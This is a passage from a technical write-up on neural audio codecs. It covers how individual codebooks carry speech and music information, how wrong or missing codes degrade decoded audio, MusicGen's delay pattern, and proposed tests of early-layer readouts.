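That loss is large. Schmidt-Traub and colleagues ran a listening test with the same codec, in which 19 people rated nine clips of speech and music from 0 to 100, with the original recording as a reference. Clips decoded from only the real first codebook averaged 23.8.

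*HARP* (2026) found that the centre frequency of the contribution to music stayed at about 575 to 620 Hz across successive groups of DAC codebooks, so the fine codes in the later codebooks mainly refine the same low-frequency content. A listener who hears only the first codebook therefore misses corrections to the instruments' main notes as well as the treble.

Leaving out codebooks is also a fairly gentle test. Many RVQ codecs are meant to work at several bitrates, so engineers often drop the last codebooks at random during training. A decoder trained this way has learned to produce sound from an incomplete stack, but it has had no comparable training with wrong codes.

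The same operation could help diagnose an early-layer readout. If a layer of MusicGen got the coarse codes right and the fine codes wrong, decoding only the first of the four codebooks should produce rough but recognizable music instead of noise. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues do not report trying this.

### What each codebook carries

For speech, researchers have examined in more detail which codebooks carry which information. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) compared codes with the units of HuBERT, a speech-recognition network. These units are clusters of HuBERT's internal vectors, and they roughly correspond to speech sounds. The researchers ran the same recordings through four codecs and through HuBERT, with 100 units, and counted which units occurred at the same moment as each code. A code that always coincided with the same unit would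 fully specify the speech sound.

| Codec | Design | Match between codes and HuBERT units |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | Ordinary RVQ | Best in the first codebook, then increasingly loose |
| SpeechTokenizer | RVQ whose first codebook learned to imitate HuBERT | Very close in the first codebook, still good in the others |
| Mimi | First codebook learned to imitate a speech model and is separate from the rest | Considerable in the later codebooks too |
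| BigCodec | One large codebook | Loose: a code's most common unit accounts for 8% of its uses on average |

Sadok and colleagues found that SpeechTokenizer's first codebook carries barely any information about the speaker's identity, the fourth carries the most, and the eighth still carries some. A wrong fourth code in that codec might therefore change the voice without changing the words.

Pitch was harder to locate. The researchers plotted the codebook entries that occur with one vowel and coloured them by pitch, but saw almost no order in any codebook. Yet a network they trained on all the codes together estimated pitch well. The combined codes can thus contain information that seems absent from each codebook, and an error in any one code may disturb it.

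*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) also found that semantic and phonetic information fades over the codebooks of EnCodec and DAC but accumulates over those of Mimi and another codec, MiMo. In *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) found that knowing the code from Mimi's first codebook removes 84% of the uncertainty about the current speech sound, while knowing the code from any one of the other seven removes 56% to 67%.

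The figures for the later codebooks may be somewhat too high, because with few recordings, a codebook that uses many different codes appears informative partly by chance. Saloev and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the codes, which still gave 22% and 29% on their two test sentences, but they report it only for the first codebook. The later codebooks probably use more codes. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (Ballier, Saloev and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 different codes from the first codebook and 823 from the eighth in over a thousand altered versions of one short sentence.

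The broadest comparison covers 17 codecs. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, rebuilt speech from the first $k$ of $K$ codebooks and ran classifiers for seven traits on the result. They then measured the agreement $\kappa(k)$ between the classifiers' decisions on the rebuilt speech and on the original, corrected for chance. The depth of a trait is the point at which agreement reaches 90% of its value with all codebooks:

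$$
d = \min\left\{ \frac{k-1}{K-1} : \kappa(k) \ge 0.9\,\kappa(K) \right\}
$$

If a codec with eight codebooks reaches this point at the fourth, the depth is 3/7, or about 0.43. On average, the speaker's sex needed the fewest codebooks, and voice quality and age needed the most. Laughter was recognizable from fewer codebooks than sneezing was. The researchers conclude that the hierarchy may not run uniformly from coarse to fine and that it depends on the trait.

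The labels "coarse" and "fine" describe the order in which the quantizer applies its codebooks, and they are only a rough guide to what a listener loses when codes are missing or wrong. Unlike Mimi, MusicGen's version of EnCodec has no first codebook trained to imitate a speech model, so DAC is probably a better guide to its behavior.

### How much damage a wrong code does

The earlier example, in which three codebooks encode the number 0.83, shows why a wrong code can do more harm than a missing one. The first codebook has the entries −1, 0 and 1, the second has −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the third has −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

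| Case | Entries | Sum | Distance from 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All codes right | 1, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| First code alone | 1 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Wrong third code | 1, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Right first code, wrong fine codes | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.57 |
| Wrong first code | 0, −0.3, 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.03 |

A wrong first code causes by far the largest error. But a correct first code followed by wrong fine codes still gives more than three times the error of the first code alone. The entry 0.1 was the right choice after −0.3, but after 0.3 it moves the sum further from the target, so a single mistake in the second codebook also makes the third code add to the error.

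The same reasoning works for vectors. Let $r$ be the correction that a codebook should supply and $g$ the entry that a generator picks. Suppose the two have the same length and differ by an angle $\theta$. Leaving the correction out gives a squared error of $\lVert r \rVert^2$, and adding $g$ gives

$$
\lVert r - g \rVert^2 = 2\lVert r \rVert^2 (1 - \cos\theta)
$$

The second value is lower only if $\theta$ is less than 60 degrees. An unrelated entry lies at about 90 degrees on average, which doubles the squared error. If a generator picks the right entry with probability $p$ and an unrelated one otherwise, the expected squared error is $2(1-p)\lVert r \rVert^2$, so the fine code helps only if it is right more than half the time. This threshold would be lower if some of the wrong entries were close to the right one. Assuming equal length is reasonable for DAC because, according to Schmidt-Traub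 and colleagues, all entries in a DAC codebook have the same length.

The decoder is nonlinear, so two errors of the same size can sound very different, and a small error in a sensitive direction can be more disturbing than a large one elsewhere. These distances therefore don't measure how bad wrong fine codes sound, which requires listening tests.

In their listening test, Schmidt-Traub and colleagues kept each clip's real first-codebook codes, used several models to predict the codes for the other eight codebooks, and decoded the result with an unchanged DAC decoder.

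| What the decoder received | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Real first codebook alone | 23.8 |
| With fine codes from a model trained to classify codes | 9.1 |
| With fine codes from a model trained on squared error | 7.6 |
| With fine codes from a model trained on the direction of the vectors | 43.4 |
| With fine codes from the researchers' own method | 54.0 |

Fine codes from the first two models made the audio sound much worse than leaving fine codes out, even though every coarse code was correct. Each model trained for only a day, so a stronger classifier might have scored higher. Still, bad fine codes alone can ruin audio, so an early layer's output could sound terrible even if its first codebook were perfect.

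The model trained on squared error failed because several fine details can fit the same coarse code, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is their average. If a correction is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, the average is 0, which matches neither.

The automatic measures also proved unreliable when compared with listeners' ratings. With the researchers' own method, FAD was best when they decoded two or three codebooks (0.43) and worsened to 0.94 with all nine. Listeners nevertheless preferred all nine, rating them 54.0 against 49.3 for three, and the researchers describe the fuller version as smoother and less crackly. Similarly, the model trained on direction did slightly worse on spectral error than the first codebook alone, but listeners rated it almost 20 points higher. Anyone who scores decoded layers only with FAD or a spectral measure could rank them wrongly.

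### Replacing codes in a working codec

Ballier and colleagues tested more directly how much each codebook matters by overwriting codes from Mimi, which produces eight codes every 80 milliseconds. When they replaced the first codebook's codes with arbitrary numbers from 1 to 100, the speech still sounded very similar to the original. When they changed several codebooks at once, they heard noise and unintelligible words. They conclude that the decoder relies heavily on the codes fitting together. The test was informal, without ratings or a count of the recordings.

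Saloev and colleagues measured a related effect with a speech recognizer, using eight sentences from one speaker. They computed the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text.

| Version | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.194 |
| Encoded and decoded by Mimi, codes unchanged | 0.493 |
| One code of the first codebook replaced | 0.493 |
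| All codes of the first codebook replaced by one constant | 0.701 |

The last two rows should be compared with 0.493, the score after encoding and decoding alone, because that step already caused many errors. Replacing one code made no difference. Replacing the whole codebook worsened the score by a further 0.208, though the result still sounded like speech. This is compatible with the informal test, since a voice can remain much the same while a recognizer transcribes fewer of the words correctly. The test used only eight sentences, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

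Neither result is much evidence of how a wrong coarse code would affect a music codec's output. Mimi's first codebook is separate from the residual stack formed by the other seven. Those seven do not encode the first one's error, so their codes remain consistent with each other when the first is wrong. In an ordinary RVQ codec, such as MusicGen's, the later codes are corrections to the original coarse code and would not fit a wrong one. The damage would probably be much greater, but nobody appears to have published a codebook-by-codebook replacement test on MusicGen's codec.

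In *Finite Scalar Quantization Enables Redundant and Transmission-Robust Neural Audio Compression*, Julian, Beeson and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary RVQ codecs with errors that affect all codebooks equally. To simulate a bad transmission line, they wrote the codes of a large set of speech recordings as bits, flipped each bit with a fixed probability, and decoded the result. With EnCodec and DAC, quality declined sharply once more than 1% of the bits were wrong.

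A code from a codebook with 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so if each bit has a 1% chance of being flipped, the chance that a code is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The researchers used six codebooks for DAC and twelve for EnCodec, so about 45% of DAC's frames and 70% of EnCodec's would contain at least one wrong code. Because a codebook's entries are in no particular order, flipping a bit is much like picking another entry at random.

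If this carries over to music, a readout with 90% of its codes right would already be near the point where quality collapses. The comparison is imperfect because an early layer's mistakes may not be random. They might fall mostly in the fine codebooks, where each one does less damage, or they might be near misses, with codes close to the correct ones. However, *Enhancing Noise Robustness for Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) found that background noise in a recording often moves EnCodec's first code only to one of the nearest alternatives, and that even these slight shifts accumulate over the codebooks into audible artifacts.

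Julian and colleagues also tested codecs that use finite scalar quantization (FSQ). An FSQ codec rounds each component of a short vector to one of a few fixed levels and combines the levels into a single code. A flipped bit changes the vector by a predictable amount, whereas in an RVQ codec the change can be of any size. Speech from their own FSQ codec, NeuCodec, stayed fairly intelligible with up to 10% of the bits flipped. With 10% flipped, over 80% of its 16-bit codes would be wrong. The effect of wrong codes on the audio therefore depends strongly on the quantizer, and a generator that makes the same number of mistakes could produce noise with one codec and tolerable speech with another.

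### Combinations outside the decoder's training

Each code in a bad readout is a valid row number that the decoder has processed many times, but most combinations of codes never occur in its training. At 50 frames per second, 20,000 hours of music, the size of MusicGen's training set, has 3.6 billion frames. Even if every frame had a different combination of four codes, they would cover only about 0.02% of the 17.6 trillion possible combinations. The decoder also uses neighbouring frames, and the number of possible sequences of frames is far larger.

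A new combination is harmless if its sum is close to vectors that occur in real audio, since neural networks can usually interpolate. Sums that no recording would produce cause problems. Suppose all the numbers in the three-codebook example lie between −1 and 1. The quantizer then uses only 19 of the 27 possible combinations. It never produces the combination 1, 0.3 and 0.1, because the sum, 1.4, is outside the range. A decoder trained on these numbers was never given 1.4, so its training doesn't determine what it will output for that sum.

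*Neural Morphing* (2026) describes a system that deliberately creates unfamiliar combinations of codes. It blends two sounds by transferring codes from one to the other before decoding, either for all nine DAC codebooks or for groups of three.

Fang and colleagues studied how much unfamiliar input affects the decoder's output in latent diffusion models. These generators start from noise and remove it step by step until they have a sequence of continuous vectors, called latents, which a decoder turns into sound. As with MusicGen, the decoder is trained only on latents that an encoder computed from real audio, but in use it receives latents from the generator.

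The two kinds of latents differ measurably. For the generator AudioX, Fang and colleagues looked for the single direction that best separates them. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a random latent of one kind scores higher along this direction than a random latent of the other kind, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.862 on MusicCaps and 0.962 on AudioCaps, a collection of everyday sounds. The difference also persisted inside the decoder.

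In all 29 pairings of a model with a dataset, generated audio had a higher (worse) Fréchet distance than audio that the same decoder rebuilt from real recordings. For the model Tango on MusicCaps, the distance was 46.80 for generated audio and 2.18 for rebuilt audio. The researchers acknowledge that this gap may reflect both bad music from the generator and poor handling of unfamiliar latents by the decoder.

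To separate the effects, they left the generator alone and trained only the decoder further. They added some noise to the latents of real recordings and had the diffusion model remove it. The resulting latents resemble generated ones but still belong to a known recording, so the decoder can learn to reproduce that recording from them. As a control, they gave another copy of the decoder the same extra training with ordinary encoder latents. The results for AudioX on MusicCaps were as follows, where the two distances use different feature networks:

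| Decoder | Fréchet distance | FAD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.56 | 1.60 |
| Further training on encoder latents | 8.87 | 1.38 |
| Further training on generation-like latents | 8.33 | 1.10 |

Roughly half of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. The other half came from adapting the decoder to the generator's output, which is good evidence that the mismatch does some harm. But the mismatch does not account for most of the gap between generated audio and rebuilt recordings. Real recordings rebuilt by the original decoder had a Fréchet distance of 4.31, so even the best decoder closed only about a quarter of that gap.

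Applying this to early-layer readouts requires an inference. Fang and colleagues note that their method does not directly apply to MusicGen, which does not remove noise step by step. MusicGen's decoder also receives sums of codebook entries instead of arbitrary vectors, so its input could differ from its training data only in which entries occur together and in what order. On the other hand, AudioX's latents come from a complete, trained generator. Codes from an early layer that was never trained to produce output are probably much further from real audio, so the mismatch may matter more.

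### Different codes for nearly the same sound

A readout can also disagree with the full model's codes without sounding wrong. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) encoded whole speech recordings, then encoded a 0.2-second slice of each one separately. The audio in the slice was identical both times, but the codes often differed because the encoder also uses the surrounding sound. The researchers report that people have difficulty telling the two decoded versions apart.

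With EnCodec, 61.49% of the codes agreed over the first three codebooks, 47.43% over the first six, 40.46% over eight and 32.77% over eleven. One can work out from these averages how agreement falls with depth:

| EnCodec codebooks | Codes that agree |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 61% |
| 4 to 6 | 33% |
| 7 and 8 | 20% |
| 9 to 11 | 12% |

Agreement over all codebooks was 39% for DAC with eight codebooks and 15% for SpeechTokenizer. Liu and colleagues say that small phase changes, which people hardly hear, also cause codes to differ. They argue that codes are harder for a generator to learn to predict when they vary without an audible reason.

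The three-codebook example shows how a tiny change in the input can change every code in the stack. The number 0.49 is closer to 0 than to 1, so its entries are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. The number 0.51 is closer to 1, so its entries are 1, −0.3 and −0.1, which sum to 0.6. Each sum is still within 0.1 of the original number.

Julian and colleagues found an extreme case in NeuCodec, an FSQ codec. They trained a second, smaller encoder while keeping the quantizer and decoder fixed. On the same recordings, the two encoders chose the same code only 2% of the time, yet the decoded speech was of similar quality, with word error rates of 2.3% and 2.8%. The codes differed mostly by small steps, with 93% of the individual levels the same or adjacent. In an RVQ codec, nearby row numbers don't necessarily represent similar vectors, so a 2% match would be much more worrying.

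Codes can also change when a codec encodes its own output. *Code Drift* (2024) repeatedly decoded and re-encoded audio and found that codecs differ greatly in how stable their codes and sound quality remain. *LILAC* (2026) reported that this drift affects almost all existing codecs and presented a speech codec whose design prevents it.

The share of an early-layer readout's codes that match the full model's is therefore a strict measure, particularly for the fine codebooks. Even when the same audio is encoded twice, the match can be far below 100%. A fairer test would also compare the summed codebook vectors, or have people listen to the decoded sound.

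The alternatives are interchangeable only as whole stacks. Taking the first entry from the stack for 0.51 and the other two from the stack for 0.49 gives 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. The opposite mixture gives −0.4. Both sums are far from 0.51 and 0.49, even though each code comes from a stack that describes one of those numbers well. A generator that draws a frame's codes independently can produce such a mixture even when each code is a reasonable choice on its own.

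## MusicGen's delay pattern: one frame predicted over several steps

Whether a generator produces such mixtures depends largely on the order in which it predicts the codes. A codec turns a recording into a grid, with a row for each codebook and a column for each frame, but a transformer works through a sequence of steps. Copet and colleagues call a schedule that assigns the cells of the grid to steps a pattern, and they tested six patterns for MusicGen. The first four steps of the three most important ones are as follows:

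| Step | Flattened | Parallel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame 1: code 1 | Frame 1: codes 1–4 | Frame 1: code 1 |
| 2 | Frame 1: code 2 | Frame 2: codes 1–4 | Frame 2: code 1; frame 1: code 2 |
| 3 | Frame 1: code 3 | Frame 3: codes 1–4 | Frame 3: code 1; frame 2: code 2; frame 1: code 3 |
| 4 | Frame 1: code 4 | Frame 4: codes 1–4 | Frame 4: code 1; frame 3: code 2; frame 2: code 3; frame 1: code 4 |

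With the flattened pattern, the model predicts one code per step, so 30 seconds of music take 6,000 steps. The parallel pattern takes one step per frame, or 1,500. The delay pattern also advances one frame per step, but each codebook runs one step behind the previous one, so finishing the last frame takes three extra steps. The *UALM* paper (2025) gives the total as $T + n_q - 1$ steps for $T$ frames and $n_q$ codebooks. For MusicGen, that is 1,503 steps, the same as the token limit Hugging Face lists for 30 seconds.

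### What each pattern assumes

A model can in principle reproduce the distribution of real codes exactly if it predicts one code at a time and takes all previous codes into account. This is the chain rule of probability:

$$
p(z) = \prod_{n} \prod_{q=1}^{4} p\!\left(z^{(q)}_n \mid z_{<n},\, z^{(<q)}_n\right)
$$

Here $z_{<n}$ denotes all codes from earlier frames, and $z^{(<q)}_n$ denotes the codes from earlier codebooks in the same frame. Yang (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling*, writes the rule in terms of entropy and points out that the equation does not favour any architecture. The patterns differ in which of these earlier codes the model can use.

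The flattened pattern keeps all the conditioning terms. The parallel pattern drops $z^{(<q)}_n$, the coarser codes of the same frame, so the model predicts a frame's fine codes without access to its coarse code. According to Copet and colleagues, this is correct only if the codes of a frame are independent given the earlier frames. Otherwise, they write, even a model with perfect individual predictions drifts from real music, and the errors compound as the clip gets longer. RVQ codes are not independent, and *F-Actor* (2026), a paper on conversational speech models, describes the dependency within a frame as strong.

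The delay pattern keeps some dependencies between codes and drops others. At step 13, for example, the model predicts the first code of frame 13 and the fourth code of frame 10. The table shows which codes the model can use for these two predictions under each pattern.

| Code to predict | Flattened | Parallel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 of frame 13 | All 48 codes of frames 1–12 | All 48 codes of frames 1–12 | 42 codes, without six fine codes of frames 10–12 |
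| Code 4 of frame 10 | 36 codes of frames 1–9 and codes 1–3 of frame 10 | 36 codes of frames 1–9 | 36 codes of frames 1–9, codes 1–3 of frame 10, and three codes of frames 11 and 12 |

With the delay pattern, the model has at least as much information when it predicts a fine code as it would with flattening, plus some information about the next two frames. It has less when it predicts a coarse code, because it must choose that code before the previous three frames are complete. *Stack-and-Delay* suggests that this limits the quality of the music. *Quantize More, Lose Less* (2025), a paper on speech generation, also describes the delay pattern as trading context for speed.

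The model also draws the four codes of a step independently. This is a milder assumption than independence within a frame, because the four codes belong to different frames, but adjacent 20-millisecond frames of music are still closely related. *Frame-Stacked Local Transformers For Efficient Multi-Codebook Speech Generation* (Fejgin, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes delay as only a partial solution.

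### Codes that are plausible singly and wrong together

In the earlier three-codebook example, the number 0.49 has the entries 0, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.51 has the entries 1, −0.3 and −0.1. Suppose a piece is equally likely to continue with either number. A perfect parallel model correctly gives both candidate entries in each codebook a probability of one half. It then draws the three codes separately, so eight combinations are equally likely. Two are the intended ones, which sum to 0.4 and 0.6. The other six sum to −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4.

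The model therefore produces a mixture three times out of four, even though every head works perfectly. With four codebooks, it would do so seven times out of eight. Under the flattened or delay pattern, the first code enters the context before the model predicts the second. The second head can then output 0.3 after a 0 and −0.3 after a 1, so no mixtures occur.

Always taking the highest-scoring code can also produce mixtures. Suppose three possible continuations have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Each has a different coarse code, but the last two share their second code. The highest-scoring coarse code then comes from the first continuation, while the highest-scoring second code comes from the other two, which give it a combined probability of 60%.

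Fejgin and colleagues measured the effect of parallel prediction in a text-to-speech model with eight codebooks. One version predicted all the codes of a frame at once, while in others a small additional network predicted them over several rounds. All versions had 16 transformer layers in total. They compared generated and real frames by a Fréchet distance on the codec's own vectors, which should rise if a model produces implausible combinations of codes. Every version with the additional network scored better than every parallel version. When the parallel model predicted two frames at once, drawing 16 codes independently instead of eight, the distance for unfamiliar speakers rose by 67%. Word error rates were similar for all versions, so the implausible combinations seem to have harmed the sound more than the words.

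It is less clear how much this depends on the quantizer. *F-Actor* treats the codebooks of an FSQ codec as independent, which would allow a model to predict them all at once. Fejgin and colleagues object that training such a codec does not directly enforce independence, and they report that predicting the codes one after another also gave better results with FSQ.

An early layer may be more prone to mixtures than the full model, because if its scores are spread over more candidates, independent draws can disagree in more ways. This is an inference, and it applies mainly to generators that use the parallel pattern.

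### What the patterns cost in quality and speed

In 2023, Copet and colleagues compared all six patterns using the smallest MusicGen model. They generated 30-second clips, computed their FAD, and had listeners rate the overall quality from 1 to 100.

| Pattern | Steps for 30 seconds | FAD (lower is better) | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 6,000 | 0.86 | 79.7 |
| Delay | 1,500 | 0.96 | 79.7 |
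| Partial flattening | 3,000 | 1.32 | 78.6 |
| Partial delay | 1,500 | 1.51 | 79.1 |
| Coarse first | 3,000 | 1.98 | 74.4 |
| Parallel | 1,500 | 2.58 | 72.2 |

Partial delay shifts all three fine codebooks together by one step. The coarse-first pattern predicts the first codebook for the whole clip, then the other three in parallel. Partial flattening alternates between predicting a frame's coarse code and its three fine codes. The listener ratings have margins of error of about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the top four patterns are practically tied.

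The main difference between partial delay and the parallel pattern is that partial delay gives the model a frame's coarse code before it predicts the fine ones. This change alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in FAD from parallel to delay, and for nearly all of the improvement in ratings. Coarse first also provides the coarse code, but it did much worse than partial delay despite taking twice as many steps. This may be because it predicts the whole coarse sequence without any fine codes in the context. If so, a model needs the fine codes of past frames to predict good coarse codes for later ones.

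The parallel version's music had a lower CLAP score than the delay version's (0.27 against 0.35), but listeners rated it about as relevant to the prompt (80.3 against 79.7). As in the speech experiment, the mixtures may have affected the sound more than the content.

*Stack-and-Delay* repeated the comparison of delay and flattening with a model of the same size. Flattening had the better FAD on music similar to the training data (0.42 against 0.69), but delay was slightly better on MusicCaps (4.91 against 5.25), so flattening's advantage in quality depends on the test set. Flattening was also much slower, taking 4.69 seconds of computing per second of music on an A100 graphics processor, against 1.07 for delay.

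Developers still use variants of the delay pattern. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one to disguise a speaker's voice in real time. With eight codebooks, a full delay would hold back the last fine code by seven steps, or 140 milliseconds, so the system caps the delay at a fixed number of steps and gives all the remaining codebooks that maximum delay. Raising the cap from one step to three improved both privacy and the quality measures. Raising it to seven improved quality only marginally more and reduced privacy. Most of the benefit seems to come from the links between the first few codebooks, although the experiment used only speech.

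The delay pattern does not make music noisy when all 24 layers run, and the music sounds better than it does with the parallel pattern. If the delay pattern contributes to the noise from an early layer, it must be because it requires hidden states that only later layers produce.

### Frame 10, from step 10 to step 13

With 2,048 (2¹¹) entries in each codebook, a size that Hugging Face's default configuration confirms, a code takes 11 bits, a frame takes 44 bits, and a second of music takes 2,200 bits. The delay pattern spreads the 44 bits of frame 10 over four steps:

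| | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 12 | Step 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook 1 | **Frame 10** | Frame 11 | Frame 12 | Frame 13 |
| Codebook 2 | Frame 9 | **Frame 10** | Frame 11 | Frame 12 |
| Codebook 3 | Frame 8 | Frame 9 | **Frame 10** | Frame 11 |
| Codebook 4 | Frame 7 | Frame 8 | Frame 9 | **Frame 10** |

Each column comes from one hidden state, so the state that predicts step 13 supplies codes for frames 13, 12, 11 and 10. The codes of frame 10 lie on the diagonal and come from four different hidden states.

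To produce a coherent frame 10, an early layer needs a usable prediction at four successive positions. Head 1 must decode the first, head 2 the second, and so on. At each position, the same 1,024 numbers must also give the other three heads predictions for other frames. The four codes must also fit together, even though the model chooses them at different steps. A layer that predicts coarse codes well but that the other three heads can't decode would produce a bad stack of codes in nearly every frame.

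The layer also needs information from earlier positions. The hidden state that predicts step 13 starts as the sum of the embeddings of the codes from step 12. The sum includes the third code of frame 10, but the second code entered one position earlier and the first code two positions earlier. Only self-attention can bring those two in, so at the input to the first layer, the state lacks the coarse code that the fourth code is supposed to help correct. Nobody appears to have measured how many layers MusicGen needs to retrieve that coarse code.

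The delay pattern also spreads the effect of a bad hidden state over more frames. Suppose none of the four heads can decode a random 10% of a layer's states. Under the parallel pattern, this would ruin 10% of the frames. Under the delay pattern, each bad state spoils one code in each of four frames, so about 34% of the frames (1 − 0.9⁴) would contain at least one wrong code, and a listener would hear errors in those frames. The damage per frame is smaller, and still only 10% of all frames would have a wrong coarse code.

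Before decoding, a researcher also has to undo the shift. Decoding the column for step 13 as if it were one frame would combine the coarse code of frame 13 with corrections for frames 12, 11 and 10. This mistake would distort even the full model's music, so decoding the last layer first is an easy way to check for it.

### How often a whole frame would match

Suppose an early layer chooses the same code as the full model with probability 0.4 in each codebook. If the four matches are independent, the probability that the whole frame matches is

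$$
0.4^4 = 0.0256
$$

or about 2.6%. At 50 frames per second, that is just over one matching frame per second. For half of the frames to match, each code would have to match about 84% of the time.

The independence assumption is probably false, because some moments, such as silence or a held note, are easier to predict than others. If each code matched with probability 0.7 in half of the frames and 0.1 in the other half, the average would still be 0.4, but about 12% of whole frames would match. In principle, with an average of 0.4 in every codebook, anywhere from 0% to 40% of whole frames could match.

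Match rates may also differ between codebooks. If they are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is again 0.4, and only 1.7% of whole frames match, assuming the codebooks match independently. The first, coarse codebook is still right in 70% of frames, so the layer's predictions could decode to recognizable music from that codebook alone but to noise from all four.

But good sound doesn't require an exact match. Codecs often give different codes to nearly identical audio, as the comparisons of repeated encodings showed. More generally, Yang points out that two signals can sound equivalent even if they differ in phase, noise texture, reverberation and small timing details. So once the content is fixed, many versions of the fine detail are equally acceptable.

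Even two codes sampled from the full model in the same context would often differ. Copet and colleagues report a perplexity of 56.1 for the smallest MusicGen, which is equivalent to 5.8 bits of uncertainty per code. If that figure is an average over the codebooks, about 23 of the 44 bits in a frame remain uncertain after the model has used the whole context. Two independent draws from 56 equally likely codes agree only 1.8% of the time. Real distributions are less even, so the true rate would be higher, but it could still be far below 40%. A low match between sampled codes is therefore weak evidence against an early layer. Comparing the top-scoring codes avoids this randomness.

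### What teacher-forced and free-running readouts break

A teacher-forced readout gives the early layer the correct earlier codes as context, but the listener hears the layer's own codes, which never enter that context. Because the delay pattern spreads each frame's codes over several steps, this can produce frames that mix incompatible codes, which the pattern is meant to prevent.

Suppose the full model continues with the stack for 0.49, whose entries are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, and an early layer wrongly predicts 1 for the coarse code. When the layer predicts the second code, its context contains the full model's 0, so it may correctly predict 0.3, and then 0.1. The codec decoder receives 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, which is outside the range of the data. The second and third codes match the full model's, but they are corrections to a coarse code of 0, and the decoder adds them to 1.

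In a free-running readout, the 1 enters the context. In this example, real data never has 0.3 after a 1, so a layer that has learned the dependency would choose −0.3 or 0 instead. Any real stack that starts with 1 sums to between 0.6 and 1. The resulting continuation differs from the full model's but is still possible. However, the layer's errors accumulate in the context.

| Pattern | Teacher-forced readout | Free-running readout |
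|---|---|---|
| Flattened | Correct history, but fine codes fit the full model's coarse code | Fine codes can fit the layer's own coarse code, but errors accumulate |
| Delay | Correct history, but fine codes fit the full model's coarse code | Fine codes can fit the layer's own coarse code, but errors accumulate, even from unfinished frames |
| Parallel | Correct history, but no link between the codes of a frame | No link between the codes of a frame, and errors accumulate |

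Both readouts therefore affect how an early layer sounds. A teacher-forced clip might sound worse than the layer's match rates suggest, because its stacks combine codes that the layer chose to go with different coarse codes. A free-running clip can still drift into noise even when its stacks are consistent.

A compromise would be to feed back the layer's codes for one frame at a time. For frame 10, a researcher would keep the full model's codes for all other frames and insert the layer's first code at step 10, its second at step 11 and its third at step 12. After reading the fourth code at step 13, the researcher would restore the original context and do the same for frame 11. The fine codes could then adapt to the layer's coarse code without errors accumulating from frame to frame. This requires several extra passes per frame, and nobody appears to have tried it.

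### A test for each codebook and each layer

The 2024 experiment on MusicGen scored whole clips. No published work appears to measure how often an early layer of a codec-token generator predicts each codebook correctly. *Language Model Based Text-to-Audio Generation* (2025) plots training progress for separate codebooks, but only for the full model's output.

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) made similar measurements for text output, applying the logit lens to two models that take audio as input. It counted a layer as correct if the layer's three highest-scoring tokens included the last layer's top token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers and rose toward 100% from layer 21 onward. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and rose steeply from layer 21. Two models of the same general kind can therefore differ greatly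 in how early an untrained readout like the logit lens begins to work, so a result for MusicGen might not carry over to another generator.

The equivalent test for MusicGen would keep the four codebooks apart. A researcher would generate clips with the full model, run the model once more over the finished codes, and save the hidden states of all 24 layers. Let $s^{(q)}_{\ell,j}(k)$ be the score that head $q$ gives to entry $k$ when it reads layer $\ell$'s state for predicting step $j$. The agreement of layer $\ell$ with the last layer $L$ on codebook $q$, over $N$ frames, is

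$$
a_{\ell,q} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_k s^{(q)}_{\ell,\,n+q-1}(k) = \arg\max_k s^{(q)}_{L,\,n+q-1}(k)\right]
$$

The bracket equals 1 if both layers have the same top code and 0 otherwise. The index $n+q-1$ accounts for the delay, so frame 10 uses steps 10 to 13. The result is a table of 24 × 4 = 96 percentages. With 100 clips of four seconds each, every cell would be based on 20,000 predictions, which should be enough to detect differences of a few percentage points.

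The researcher would then repeat the measurement with a trained readout, using a separate translating map for each codebook and testing on clips not used in training. If an early layer agreed poorly with the last layer under the untrained readout but well under the trained one, the untrained readout would have caused the poor agreement. If the trained readout predicted the first codebook well from layer 8 but the fourth only from layer 20, that would support the idea that MusicGen resolves fine acoustic detail late, which is so far an inference. If all four codebooks improved at the same depth, the coarse-to-fine hierarchy would be a poor explanation for the noise.

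Comparisons between codebooks can mislead because the full model may give many fine codes nearly equal probability. A tiny change in the scores could then alter its top choice without an audible difference. Measuring how far the two layers' probabilities diverge would reveal such cases, as would comparing the codebook vectors of the top codes. The comparisons also need a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common code in each codebook.

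The same saved states would allow a listening test. One version of each clip would combine the full model's coarse codes with the early layer's fine codes, and another would contain the coarse codes alone. If listeners preferred the coarse codes alone, the early layer's fine codes would be making the clip sound worse, as the fine codes from two of the models did in the DAC listening test.

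## AudioGen with twelve codebooks: why fine codes are hard to predict

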